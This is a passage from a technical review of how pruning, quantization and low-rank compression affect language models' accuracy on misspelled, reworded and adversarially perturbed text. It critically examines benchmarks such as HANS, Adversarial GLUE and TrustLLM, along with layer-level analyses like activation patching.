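On altered descriptions, all three recovered models also beat their dense originals, and Yang and colleagues conclude that recovery training can improve robustness. But clean scores rose too, so the results don't support a conclusion about robustness specifically. The excess loss after recovery has no consistent sign. On descriptions it is −0.6 points for CodeQwen, 1.8 for NxCode and 0.6 for CodeSlerp, and on function names it is −1.2, 2.4 and −2.4. The comparison also mixes pruning with extra training, since the dense models weren't trained on the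 new exercises. Fine-tuning a dense model on the same data would show how much of the improvement comes from repairing the damage from pruning.

If pruning makes these models more fragile, the syntax results are the most likely place to see it. After recovery, the pruned models overtook the dense ones on clean problems but stayed 5.5 to 6.1 points behind on half-written functions with altered syntax. They also caught up on predicting what code outputs, which makes a general weakness in reading code a less convincing explanation for the gap than it was before recovery. But the training data contained about 100,000 exercises in output prediction, and practice at that task may not help a model finish a half-written function. Running the dense and recovered models on the same half-written functions without alterations would show whether the altered syntax causes the gap.

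### When the task itself changes

Yang and colleagues also used EvoEval, a benchmark that turns HumanEval problems into new ones with different correct solutions. A drop in score on these problems is therefore not a failure of invariance and cannot be used to calculate excess loss. The table gives the scores averaged over the three models.

| Kind of new problem | Dense | Pruned | After recovery |
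|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to a requirement | 60.7 | 60.7 | 63.7 |
| Helper functions supplied | 54.3 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| Story or unusual narrative | 35.0 | 24.3 | 34.7 |
| Extra constraints or steps | 35.7 | 28.7 | 30.3 |
| Two problems combined | 26.3 | 23.3 | 20.0 |

The problems with a small change to a requirement come close to testing whether a model distinguishes between similar prompts. Some invert a condition, so a model that writes the solution to the familiar problem will fail. Pruning did not lower the average score on these problems, so there is no sign that the pruned models achieved their scores on perturbed prompts by being less sensitive to detail. However, the dense models score 77.4% on HumanEval and only 60.7% on these problems, which fits the suspicion that they rely partly on recall.

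Pruning lowered scores on problems told as stories by much more, nearly 11 points, and recovery training restored almost all of the loss. Users often surround a requirement with irrelevant words, as these stories do, so this may be a real weakness of the pruned models. But the story problems are also new and difficult, and EvoEval has no plain version of each one, so the effect of the narrative can't be separated from that of the difficulty. On combined problems, recovery training lowered scores further, from 23.3% to 20.0%, so fine-tuning on ordinary exercises apparently doesn't restore every ability and may narrow some.

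### Removing half of a general model

A 22% cut may be too mild to reveal much. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) evaluates two public models that Nvidia made by cutting Llama-3.1-8B roughly in half and then distilling. Minitron-Depth has fewer layers, and Minitron-Width has narrower ones. The paper evaluates them on clean tests of knowledge and reasoning and on TrustLLM, a suite of reliability tests whose robustness part includes perturbed text.

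| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Minitron-Depth | Minitron-Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 61.4 | 60.9 | 58.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 53.5 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 79.1 | 69.5 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 76.8 | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 28.3 | 14.0 | 12.7 |
| Adversarial GLUE (attacked text) | 44.2 | 40.1 | 36.4 |
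| AdvInstruction (perturbed instructions) | 71.0 | 70.5 | 70.4 |
| ToolE (requests that call for tools) | 68.5 | 24.9 | 18.7 |

Minitron-Depth keeps 84% of the dense model's overall robustness score, and Minitron-Width keeps 79%. Most of the loss comes from ToolE, where both pruned models' scores collapse. ToolE tests requests outside a model's usual range but doesn't perturb the text. Pruned models that follow instructions half as well as the original could easily fail such a test even when the requests are spelled perfectly. On the two tests that perturb text, taken together, Minitron-Depth keeps 96% of the dense model's score and Minitron-Width keeps 93%.

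Even those figures need care, because AdvInstruction hardly separates good models from bad ones. Every model that von Rad and colleagues tested scores between 70.3 and 71.3. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that semi-structured pruning had badly damaged scores 70.9, despite scoring only 4.4% on GSM8K and 27.6% on MMLU. Averaging AdvInstruction with Adversarial GLUE therefore makes any loss look smaller.

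The remaining benchmark is Adversarial GLUE, the collection of attacked sentences that people had checked for unchanged meaning. The figure in the table combines accuracy on attacked text with the share of attacks that succeed. Von Rad and colleagues write it as success rate minus accuracy but treat a high score as good, so they presumably mean accuracy minus success rate. They do not report accuracy on the original sentences, so readers cannot calculate the excess loss.

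As a rough calculation, suppose that 80% of a model's correct answers survive the attacks, both before and after pruning. If pruning lowers accuracy on the original sentences by five points, accuracy on the attacked ones falls by four, and so does the combined score. Minitron-Depth's loss of 4.1 points is therefore consistent with a clean loss of about five points and no added fragility, and it lost more than five points on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Minitron-Width's loss of 7.8 points would require a clean loss of nearly ten, but it lost only three to five points on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. This gap could hint at added fragility, but it could also come from poorer instruction following, since a classification answer in the wrong format counts as an error whether or not the sentence was attacked.

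Minitron-Width does better than the other model at maths and on two of the three knowledge tests, but it scores 3.7 points lower on attacked text. With 912 test sentences and one model of each kind, that difference could be chance. If it held up, it would mean that the model with better clean scores can be the worse choice for messy input.

Across all 17 compressed models in the study, most of them quantized or pruned without structure, the robustness score correlated positively with performance on clean tests. Safety, fairness and privacy scores showed no significant correlation with it, and von Rad and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to those three. The robustness correlation is consistent with compressed models failing on perturbed text mostly because they had become worse in general. But the robustness score includes accuracy, so some correlation would appear anyway.

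### A high score from a badly damaged model

An older benchmark seems to give structured pruning a much better result. Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *LLMCBench*, compared seven compression methods, including LLM-Pruner, the gradient-based structured method, with half of the network removed. Their score for trustworthiness combines Adversarial GLUE with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions:

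$$\text{trust score} = 100\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_{\text{rob}}^2 + r_{\text{tru}}^2\right)}$$

Each $r$ is the compressed model's accuracy divided by the dense model's, averaged over models. $r_{\text{rob}}$ uses Adversarial GLUE and $r_{\text{tru}}$ uses TruthfulQA. LLM-Pruner scored 94.09, the best of the pruning methods. Unstructured pruning scored below 90, although it reduced performance on clean tests far less. Yang, He and colleagues take this as evidence that a method can preserve trustworthiness without preserving performance.

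The floor effect offers a simpler explanation. On clean MMLU, pruning with LLM-Pruner lowered LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from 40.5% to 24.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Two of the tasks in Adversarial GLUE are attacked versions of MNLI and QNLI, and LLMCBench also includes the clean originals. MNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. On the clean version, the pruned LLaMA-2-7B scored 34.3% and the dense model 44.3%. QNLI has two possible answers, so guessing gives about 50%, and even the dense model scored only 50.5%. A pruned model can therefore get a high robustness score because its accuracy on clean input is already close to chance and has little room to fall.

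Combining the two ratios also makes it impossible to tell which one is responsible for the score. A model that keeps 80% of its original accuracy on attacked text and rises to 106% on TruthfulQA scores 94, the same as a model that keeps 94% on both. LLMCBench therefore can't be used to estimate the excess loss from structured pruning.

### Benchmarks that leave structured pruning out

Two other studies often cited in discussions of pruning and trustworthiness do not test structured pruning. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) applied five compression techniques to three language models and measured eight aspects of trustworthiness. They found that pruning significantly reduced trustworthiness even at 50% sparsity, while storing the weights in 4 bits preserved it. The pruning commands in their published code, *comp trust*, apply three methods in a semi-structured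 2:4 pattern, which sets scattered weights to zero but leaves all layers, heads and neurons in place. The pruning result therefore can't be assumed to hold for a model that has lost whole layers.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, left out structured pruning because it often lowers performance badly without retraining. They used SparseGPT and Wanda to prune three models of seven or eight billion parameters, both without a fixed pattern (unstructured pruning) and in regular patterns. Llama-3.1-8B's robustness score fell from 71.6% to about 61% with unstructured pruning, and to 47.3% with Wanda's 2:4 pattern. Stricter patterns generally did more damage. The robustness score averages several TrustLLM tests, including tests on attacked text and unfamiliar tasks, but the paper reports neither the separate test scores nor matching scores on clean input.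 As the Minitron results show, unfamiliar tasks can account for most of a fall in such an average.

These scores are also unstable. Lin and colleagues and von Rad and colleagues both pruned Qwen2.5-7B with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern and tested its robustness with TrustLLM. The pruned model kept 97% of the dense model's robustness in von Rad and colleagues' results, but 84% in Lin and colleagues'. The two groups calculated their averages differently and used different calibration text, one using web pages and the other Wikipedia articles. Whatever the cause, the 13-point gap between two nearly identical measurements is larger than the effect of pruning on attacked text suggested by either Minitron model's combined noise score.

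### Quantization and low-rank compression

Quantization, which keeps every component but stores its weights with fewer bits, usually lowers robustness scores less than pruning does. On Adversarial GLUE, von Rad and colleagues' three quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B score between 42.3 and 48.1, compared with 44.2 for the dense model. Lin and colleagues found no loss of robustness in Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits. Smaller models can tolerate quantization less well, and the effect depends on the method. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 66.4% to 58.8% with one 4-bit method, AWQ, but rose slightly, to 67.2%, with another, GPTQ.

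Quantized models also lose much less than pruned models on clean tests. All three quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B kept at least 97% of its score on knowledge questions, so they had less general damage to carry over to perturbed text. The comparison therefore doesn't show that removing components harms robustness in a way that rounding does not. A fair test would need a quantized and a pruned model with the same clean accuracy.

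Low-rank compression replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones that together contain fewer numbers. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) examines its effects on adversarial robustness, privacy, ethics and fairness, and uses gradients to find the layers that contribute most to each. Von Rad and colleagues tested a related method, Low-Rank Clone, which compresses a model's weights through learned projections and then trains the smaller model to imitate the original. Applied to Qwen2.5-7B, it produced a model 43% smaller. The smaller model lost about a quarter of the original's score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, falling from 86.7% to 64.3%. On Adversarial GLUE, which uses attacked text, it scored 42.9, almost equal to the original's 43.2. The experiments did not include a matching Minitron version of Qwen2.5-7B, so they don't show whether deleting layers or neurons outright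 would have the same result.

### How far the evidence goes

These measurements are evidence against a large effect from light pruning. Removing about a fifth of a code model's parameters did not make it collapse on renamed functions or misspelled descriptions, and any extra loss was too small to detect with 164 problems. Models pruned to around half their parameters and then distilled at length score lower on attacked text, but a general loss of ability could explain most of the drop. The results contain no usable pair of clean and perturbed scores for the range in between, where pruning without recovery training starts to do visible damage on clean tests.

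They also do not compare pruning criteria on perturbed input. The Flab-Pruner experiments found large differences between criteria, but only on clean problems. The calibration text may also matter for perturbed input. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated on maths and science questions instead of the usual web text, an unstructured pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B solved 55.0% of GSM8K, up from 36.9%. Misspelled calibration text might similarly help a pruned model keep its ability to read misspelled words, but this extrapolates from another kind of pruning and a different ability.

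A much more precise measurement would be easy to make. The Minitron models are public, and Kodavali and Singh have already tested other models on misspelled versions of MMLU. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so running Llama-3.1-8B and both Minitron models on the clean and misspelled versions would measure the excess loss with a standard error below one point, compared with about seven points on HumanEval.

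## Earlier experiments on smaller language models, and why they disagree

Most of the earlier evidence on pruning and robustness comes from BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018. BERT-base has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and 109 million parameters, so Llama-3.1-8B is more than 70 times as large. Unlike Llama, BERT doesn't write text. Developers fine-tune it for a single task by training it further on labelled examples, and in these experiments researchers pruned it during or after fine-tuning. The results look contradictory. One group found that pruning made BERT less robust, a second found that it made a multilingual version far more robust, and a third found a slight gain that disappeared with more training.

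### Pruning and shortcuts

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, tested BERT on three tasks: MNLI (the sentence-inference task described earlier), FEVER (checking claims against evidence) and QQP (deciding whether two questions mean the same thing). A model can do well on all three by using shortcuts, cues that happen to go with the right answer in the training data. For example, two sentences that share most of their words usually agree. In HANS, a set of 30,000 synthetic sentence pairs, word overlap doesn't predict the answer. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" contain the same words, but neither implies the other.

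Du and colleagues used two kinds of pruning, both during fine-tuning. In magnitude pruning, which is unstructured, they set the smallest weights to zero in several rounds. In structured pruning, they removed the 28 attention heads whose masking would change the loss least, as estimated from the gradient of the loss. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last column, HANS is the perturbed test.

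| Model | MNLI | HANS | Excess loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BERT | 84.2 | 59.8 | – |
| 20% of weights zeroed | 84.4 | 55.5 | 4.5 |
| 40% of weights zeroed | 84.0 | 54.7 | 4.9 |
| 60% of weights zeroed | 83.4 | 52.8 | 6.2 |
| 70% of weights zeroed | 81.8 | 52.2 | 5.2 |
| 28 heads removed (three versions) | 84.0–84.2 | 53.7–55.5 | 4.2–6.1 |

Removing a fifth of the heads lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points on MNLI but by four to six points on HANS. This is the clearest sign in the BERT experiments that structured pruning can do damage that doesn't show up in clean scores. However, guessing gives about 50% on HANS, and even the dense model scored only 9.8 points above that, so it had little ability to lose. The head-pruned versions scored 3.7 to 5.5 points above chance. BERT models with similar clean scores can also generalise very differently from one training run to the next,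 and each of these figures is an average of only three runs.

Du and colleagues summarise the damage with a ratio they call relative bias. With $D$ for the dense model's accuracy and $P$ for the pruned model's, on the ordinary test and the shifted one, it is

$$F_{\text{bias}} = \frac{(P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{shifted}})/P_{\text{clean}}}{(D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{shifted}})/D_{\text{clean}}}$$

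A value above 1 means the pruned model has the larger relative drop. With 40% of the weights zeroed, the ratio was 1.20 on MNLI and 1.05 on both FEVER and QQP. The head-pruned versions, tested only on MNLI, had ratios of 1.17 to 1.25. For comparison, a model that kept its full MNLI score but guessed on HANS would have a ratio of 1.40.

The evidence from FEVER is much weaker. At 40% sparsity, accuracy fell by 1.7 and 0.5 points on two shifted tests of 712 claims each, and these drops could be due to chance. On the shifted QQP tests, dense BERT already scored below 50% because words shared between the two questions led it to wrong answers, and pruning lowered its scores by 2.3 points.

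To find the cause, Du and colleagues used an existing division of the MNLI development set into easy and hard pairs. Its creators had trained a classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. They labelled a pair easy if the classifier still gave the right answer, because the sentence then probably contained a giveaway. With 40% of its weights zeroed, BERT scored 91.0% on the easy pairs and 74.9% on the hard ones, a gap of 16.1 points. With 85% zeroed, the gap was 22.7 points. Du and colleagues conclude that compressed models overfit the shortcuts.

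A simpler possible explanation is that pruning weakens a model in general, and a weaker model fails hard questions first, whatever makes them hard. The 85% result also comes from a badly damaged model, since Du and colleagues stopped their main comparison at 70%, where they say training becomes unstable. Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *As easy as PIE*, found a similar pattern without looking at shortcuts. They applied eight methods of removing individual weights to BERT and to an older type of network, and collected the texts on which the dense and pruned models disagreed. These texts were longer on average and contained more difficult words. Accuracy fell much more on them than on the whole test set, partly because the selection excluded texts whose answers didn't change.

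### Training the pruned model to be less sure

Du and colleagues' remedy, Robust Model Compression (RMC), makes the pruned model less confident about easy examples. They first prune BERT to five sparsity levels, record the loss on every training example at each level, and treat the examples whose loss varies most as the hardest. On the development set, this method matched the existing easy and hard labels for 82.8% of the pairs.

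They then train the pruned model to imitate the dense model's probabilities, after softening them:

$$s_j = \frac{p_j^{\,d}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,d}}$$

Here $p_j$ is the dense model's probability for answer $j$, and $d$ is the example's difficulty, from 1 for the hardest example to a minimum (0.5 for MNLI) for the easiest. The probabilities stay the same at $d = 1$, while at $d = 0.5$, probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% become about 69%, 21% and 10%. Training therefore does less to make the pruned model very confident because of a giveaway.

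In a model with 40% of its weights zeroed, RMC raised accuracy on HANS from 54.7% to 58.6%, close to the dense model's 59.8%. Ordinary distillation reached only 56.2%. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.0% to 84.2% with RMC. On the shifted FEVER tests, RMC brought the pruned model to 61.9% and 66.4%, above the dense model's 58.9% and 64.5%. The gains on QQP were between one and two points. RMC also narrowed the gap between easy and hard MNLI pairs from 16.1 to 14.4 points, partly by lowering accuracy on the easy ones.

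These results don't show that RMC would help after structured pruning, because Du and colleagues tested it only on magnitude-pruned and distilled models. They also didn't train a dense BERT on the softened probabilities, which might have gained as much. The FEVER scores above the dense model's suggest that some of the gain comes from better training in general.

### A multilingual model that pruning seemed to rescue

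Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned multilingual BERT to find the names of people, places and organisations in 40 languages, and zeroed its smallest weights during fine-tuning. They perturbed the input by swapping each name for another of the same type, so that "It is found in Peru" became "It is found in Carbon Cliff, Illinois".

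They ran the experiment with and without pruning the embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token. Embeddings account for 91 million of the model's 177 million parameters. The table gives average F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of names the model finds with the share of its labels that are correct.

| Model | Original names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 88.0 | 1.8 |
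| 50% zeroed, embeddings intact | 88.3 | 72.9 |
| 90% zeroed, embeddings intact | 84.9 | 70.3 |
| 50% zeroed, including embeddings | 88.1 | 0.5 |
| 90% zeroed, including embeddings | 83.4 | 2.1 |

Pruning half of the weights outside the embeddings gives an excess loss of about −71 points, a very large gain in robustness. Ogueji and colleagues suggest that the dense model had overfitted to typical names and their contexts, and that pruning prevented this. They support this explanation with their finding that the dense model did better in languages where the training and test sets shared more names.

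But overfitting doesn't easily explain such abrupt changes. Preliminary runs at 10–40% sparsity gave results similar to those at 50–70%, so the score on swapped names apparently jumps from almost nothing to around 70 when a tenth of the weights are removed. Pruning the embeddings as well eliminates the whole gain but hardly affects the score on original names. It is also odd that a model that labels most names correctly should fail on nearly every swapped one, since the replacements are real names too. Ogueji and colleagues list noisy labels as a limitation, but these don't explain the pattern either, because the labels were the same for all the models. An unnoticed difference in how the models were trained or evaluated could produce it, though there is no direct evidence of one. The result needs replication before it can count as strong evidence that pruning helps.

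### Attacks before and after further training

In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) removed 45% of BERT's attention heads after fine-tuning it on MNLI. They then attacked the model with TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones until the model's answer changes. They also tested models trained further after pruning, and a model that kept only BERT's bottom six layers, a simple form of depth pruning.

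| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense BERT | 84.5 | 8.1 | 9.6% |
| 45% of heads removed | 80.9 | 9.1 | 11.2% |
| Heads removed, then fine-tuned | 83.2 | 7.2 | 8.7% |
| Heads removed, then distilled | 84.2 | 8.3 | 9.9% |
| Top six layers removed, then fine-tuned | 81.1 | 4.4 | 5.4% |

Removing heads slightly raised accuracy under attack, including on SST-2, a sentiment test, where it rose from 7.5% to 8.1%. Further fine-tuning on MNLI then recovered most of the clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack to below the dense model's. Xu and colleagues think the pruned model overfitted the data again. Distillation recovered even more clean accuracy without this drop.

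The same thing happened with quantization, but the effect was larger. Storing BERT's weights in 8 bits raised accuracy under attack to 40.2%, and fine-tuning the quantized model lowered it to 7.1%. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to regularisation, with rounding preventing the model from fitting its training data too closely. Rounding may also hide the small shifts in probability that guide TextFooler's search. That would make the model harder to attack without making it any better at interpreting reworded text.

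The pruned models differ little in absolute terms because the attack leaves every model's accuracy below 10%. The choice of measure matters a lot for the six-layer model. Its excess loss is only 0.3 points because of this floor effect, but the share of clean accuracy it keeps is little more than half of dense BERT's share.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the three groups tested different abilities. HANS mainly tests whether a model notices that a small change in word order alters the meaning. Swapped names and TextFooler test whether a model keeps the same answer after edits that shouldn't change it. A pruned model that has become less sensitive to exact wording could do worse on HANS and slightly better under attack, so Du and colleagues and Xu and colleagues could both be right. TextFooler's edits may also change the meaning of some sentences, as the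 attacks behind Adversarial GLUE often did.

Whether the pruning is structured doesn't explain the disagreement. Du and colleagues found a loss on HANS with both kinds, while Xu and colleagues found a small gain with head pruning, the structured method Du and colleagues also used. Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024) compared the two kinds more directly in *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, although they used no perturbed text. They divided MNLI into groups by correct answer and by whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never". Average accuracy was almost the same after removing 40% of the heads (81.5%) as after zeroing 40% of the weights (81.8%). But accuracy on the worst group fell from 64.1% in the dense model to 60.9% after removing heads, and rose to 67.3% after zeroing weights.

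Head pruning therefore did more harm to the worst group, even though it removed only about a tenth of BERT's parameters. At 80%, weight pruning did more harm, and the worst group scored 40.3%, compared with 52.6% after head pruning. The effect also depended on the dataset. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments to be classified as toxic or not, both methods raised accuracy on the worst group at every level that Gee and colleagues tried.

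The embeddings also can't explain why Ogueji and colleagues' result differs from Du and colleagues'. Both studies left the embeddings intact during magnitude pruning, but Du and colleagues found a loss with BERT, while Ogueji and colleagues found a large gain. Pruning the embeddings doesn't always remove the benefit. In *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) applied pruning to nearly all the weights of small translation models, including the embeddings, while training them on religious texts. With 200,000 sentence pairs per language, models with 90% of their weights zeroed translated text from unfamiliar sources, such as software manuals, better than dense models did.

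The amount of training data seems to matter more. When Ahia and colleagues trained the German model on 1.9 million pairs instead of 200,000, the pruned model lost its relative advantage on unfamiliar text. On the least typical training sentences, the dense German model scored 62.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, and the pruned model 24.9. On comparable sentences that neither had seen, the dense model scored 22.4 and the pruned model 23.1. The dense model had evidently memorised many unusual training sentences without learning much that it could apply to new ones. Pruning during training limits this kind of memorisation, and may help most when a model has few training examples.

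Studies of image recognition disagree similarly. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, review experiments in which pruning made networks more or less vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. They found that retraining after pruning usually improved robustness, whereas Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning reduced it. The retraining data may explain some of this difference, since one of the image studies retrained on altered copies of its images, while Xu and colleagues used the ordinary task data. Pavlitska and colleagues also report that, beyond a critical amount of pruning, robustness falls before accuracy does. BERT's scores on HANS and MNLI follow a similar pattern, although HANS is a very different test.

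### What carries over to today's generative models

Explanations based on overfitting during fine-tuning apply least to current practice, because developers often prune a finished general-purpose model without retraining it. Removing layers can't prevent memorisation that has already happened, so the gains that Ahia and colleagues and Ogueji and colleagues report are a poor guide to the effects of such pruning. Overfitting becomes relevant again if developers follow pruning with recovery training on a narrow set of clean examples. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that distillation is then the safer choice, but the differences they found were only one or two points.

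The warning about embeddings applies only to pruning methods that change them. Depth pruning doesn't, and neither does removing attention heads or feed-forward neurons. Width pruning that shrinks the hidden state deletes dimensions from every token's vector, and Flab-Pruner deletes the vectors of whole tokens. Either might affect rare or misspelled words more than common ones. Ogueji and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether this happens, because they zeroed small numbers scattered through the embeddings instead of deleting dimensions or tokens.

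Shortcuts remain a problem in large models. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that link certain keywords to certain answer options, and proposes pruning the neurons responsible. Pruning could therefore strengthen or weaken a model's reliance on shortcuts, depending on what it removes. Du and colleagues' figures probably don't transfer directly to general-purpose models that haven't been fine-tuned on MNLI, because these models have had less opportunity to learn the shortcuts particular to that dataset.

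Better evidence supports the finding that pruning harms performance most on hard examples. *Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) argues that removing small weights from pre-trained language models does lasting harm to their performance on difficult tasks. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, found a similar pattern after structured pruning without recovery training. They removed 30% of the feed-forward neurons from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, and gave the pruned model 512 attempts at each programming problem. It solved 97.5% as many problems as the unpruned model on HumanEval+, but only 67.6% as many on the harder LiveCodeBench.

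Pruning reduced the model's success rate more on some problems than on others, even among those the dense model had always solved. Song and Zheng took the LiveCodeBench problems that the dense model had answered correctly on every attempt and split them into halves by the length of its responses. After pruning, the success rate per attempt was 65.0% on the half with shorter responses and 29.9% on the other half. Each half contains only 14 problems, and the pattern was less consistent in mathematics and for other kinds of pruning.

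Song and Zheng used only clean prompts, so the link to robustness is an inference. Typos make a question harder to read. If that difficulty adds to the difficulty of the problem itself, a pruned model's performance should drop most on hard questions that also contain typos. Much of that drop might not show up on an easy test such as HumanEval.

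## Which layers deal with noisy input

If certain layers help a model handle typos, removing them should reduce accuracy more on misspelled text than on clean text. Several studies have looked for such layers but disagree about where they are, partly because they measure different things. None of the studies removed whole layers to test whether robustness fell.

### Three measures of a layer's role

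In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of deciding which layers are responsible when noisy input makes a model fail. They tested five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters, mainly on GSM8K. Most of the noise changed 5% or 10% of the characters to imitate typos, scanning errors, stray spaces, wrong capitals or misheard speech. They also replaced words with homophones.

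Divergence measures how much the noise changes the hidden states at a layer:

$$\mathrm{LRD}(L) = 1 - \cos\left(\bar{h}^{(L)}_{\text{clean}},\ \bar{h}^{(L)}_{\text{noisy}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{h}^{(L)}$ is the average hidden state over all the tokens of a text at layer $L$. The divergence is zero if the clean and noisy averages point in the same direction. (Block Influence, a common pruning score, also uses a cosine, but it compares a layer's input with its output on one text.)

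Activation patching tests how changing the hidden state at one layer affects the model's answers. The researchers take problems that the model solves in their clean version but fails in their noisy version. For each problem, they run the model on the noisy version, replace the hidden state at one layer with the one from the clean version, and let the model continue. The layer's score is the share of these problems that the model then answers correctly.

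For the third measure, repair, Labiosa and colleagues add an adapter (a small set of extra weights) to five neighbouring layers and train it on noisy problems while keeping the rest of the model fixed. The score is the change in accuracy on noisy problems.

### Where noise fades and where it builds up

Divergence follows one of two patterns. The table gives the share of the initial divergence that has gone by the last layer.

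| Model | Typos | Scanning errors | Homophones | Trend with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 39.5% | 60.0% | 56.5% | flat or falling |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34.5% | 35.5% | 51.5% | flat or falling |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 3.5% | 34.5% | rising |
| Mistral-7B | 1.5% | 4.5% | 38.0% | rising |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.8% | 5.2% | 39.8% | rising |

In Phi-3.5 and Gemma, noise changes the hidden states a lot in the first layers, and later layers reduce that change somewhat. In the other three models, the change starts small and grows towards the output. The growth is stronger in larger models. The average divergence in the deepest third of the layers is 1.6 times that in the shallowest third for Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.9 times with 7 billion and 4.1 times with 14 billion.

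The models' answers don't suggest that a growing divergence is a sign of fragility. On three further kinds of typo, Llama-3-8B's divergence at the last layer was four to five times Phi-3.5's. Yet Llama-3-8B kept 87–90% of the answers it had got right on clean text, while Phi-3.5 kept only 60–72%.

Divergence in the late layers is somewhat related to failure. In Phi-3.5, problems the model fails once noise is added and problems it still solves have about the same divergence up to layer 14. The two groups begin to separate at around layer 20 and differ most in layers 28 to 32, by roughly half a standard deviation for most kinds of noise. The other four models show the same late separation.

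Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, measured the disturbance differently, with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to describe a hidden state $x$ using a few features from a large dictionary:

$$z = \max(0,\ Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

Most entries of $z$ are zero, and each non-zero entry marks an active feature. Suresh and colleagues found that typos activate features that the clean text does not. They first showed this in a toy model trained only on typo-free children's stories, with each letter as a separate token. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features were active. This increase could not have come from typos splitting words into more tokens, since the words were already split into letters.

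In Llama 3.1 8B, typos also activated extra features, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.7% to 51.0% with typos in only 5% of the words. Kodavali and Singh found a much smaller loss for the instruction-tuned version, 7.1 points with typos in half the words. Oddly, GPT-4o mini also lost 7.3 points at 5% but only another 6.1 when the share of misspelled words rose to 75%. Some other difference between the clean and misspelled runs may have contributed to the drop at 5%. The Llama features come from layer 19 alone, so they show that typos disturb the model but not which layers deal with them.

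### Restoring the clean state

Patching points to layers much earlier than those where failures become visible. In Phi-3.5, it worked best in layers 1 to 8. In Llama-3-8B, it worked best at layer 1 and still had a clear effect through layer 8. Labiosa and colleagues treat these two models as their reliable cases. As a check, they replaced the hidden states at every layer at once, which should repair nearly all failures. This repaired 100% of failures in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama-3-8B, but at most 67% in the other three models.

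Divergence and patching scores were negatively correlated across layers, at −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3-8B, so restoring the clean state tended to help least in the layers where noise had changed it most. But neighbouring layers behave alike, so Labiosa and colleagues estimate that each model provides only three to five independent observations. Even a perfect rank correlation over five observations has a p-value of about 0.017, so the reported value of below 0.001 looks too low. Among the unreliable cases, the correlation was −0.75 for Mistral, close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B and positive for Gemma.

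The Phi-3.5 result is also hard to reconcile with its divergence pattern, because divergence and patching scores are both supposed to be high in its early layers. A sharp peak at the start followed by a slow rise might explain the discrepancy, since a rank correlation gives one extreme layer little weight.

Early layers may score higher partly because of how patching works. If the patch covers the whole prompt, every later layer processes the clean version, so a patch at layer 1 leaves almost the entire network working on clean text. A patch at layer 30 comes after 29 layers have processed the typos, and the model can still use what those layers stored when it generates the next words. An early layer could therefore score high simply because the noise had not yet done much damage, whether or not that layer helps to correct it.

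Results from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fit this interpretation. Patching a single layer repaired 73% of failures on average in the first third of the network, 71% in the middle third and 42% in the last. Inserting random states also repaired 20.5% of failures, so the true effects of patching are probably smaller than these figures.

Patching gave a different answer for code models. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing*, describe CREME, a method that finds a key layer for each altered prompt and then edits it. They score layer $\ell$ by how much of the lost accuracy a patch restores:

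$$\text{restoration}_\ell = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}^{\text{patched}}_\ell - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{pert}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{pert}}}$$

For example, if a model's programs pass 80% of the time with the clean prompt, 20% with the altered one and 65% after a layer is patched, that layer recovers 75% of the drop. In CodeLlama-7B, layers 28 and 30 together accounted for more than 40% of the key layers. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, layer 17 was the most common key layer. With changes such as keyboard typos and synonyms, the key layer was more often layer 30 in CodeLlama and layer 26 in the Qwen model.

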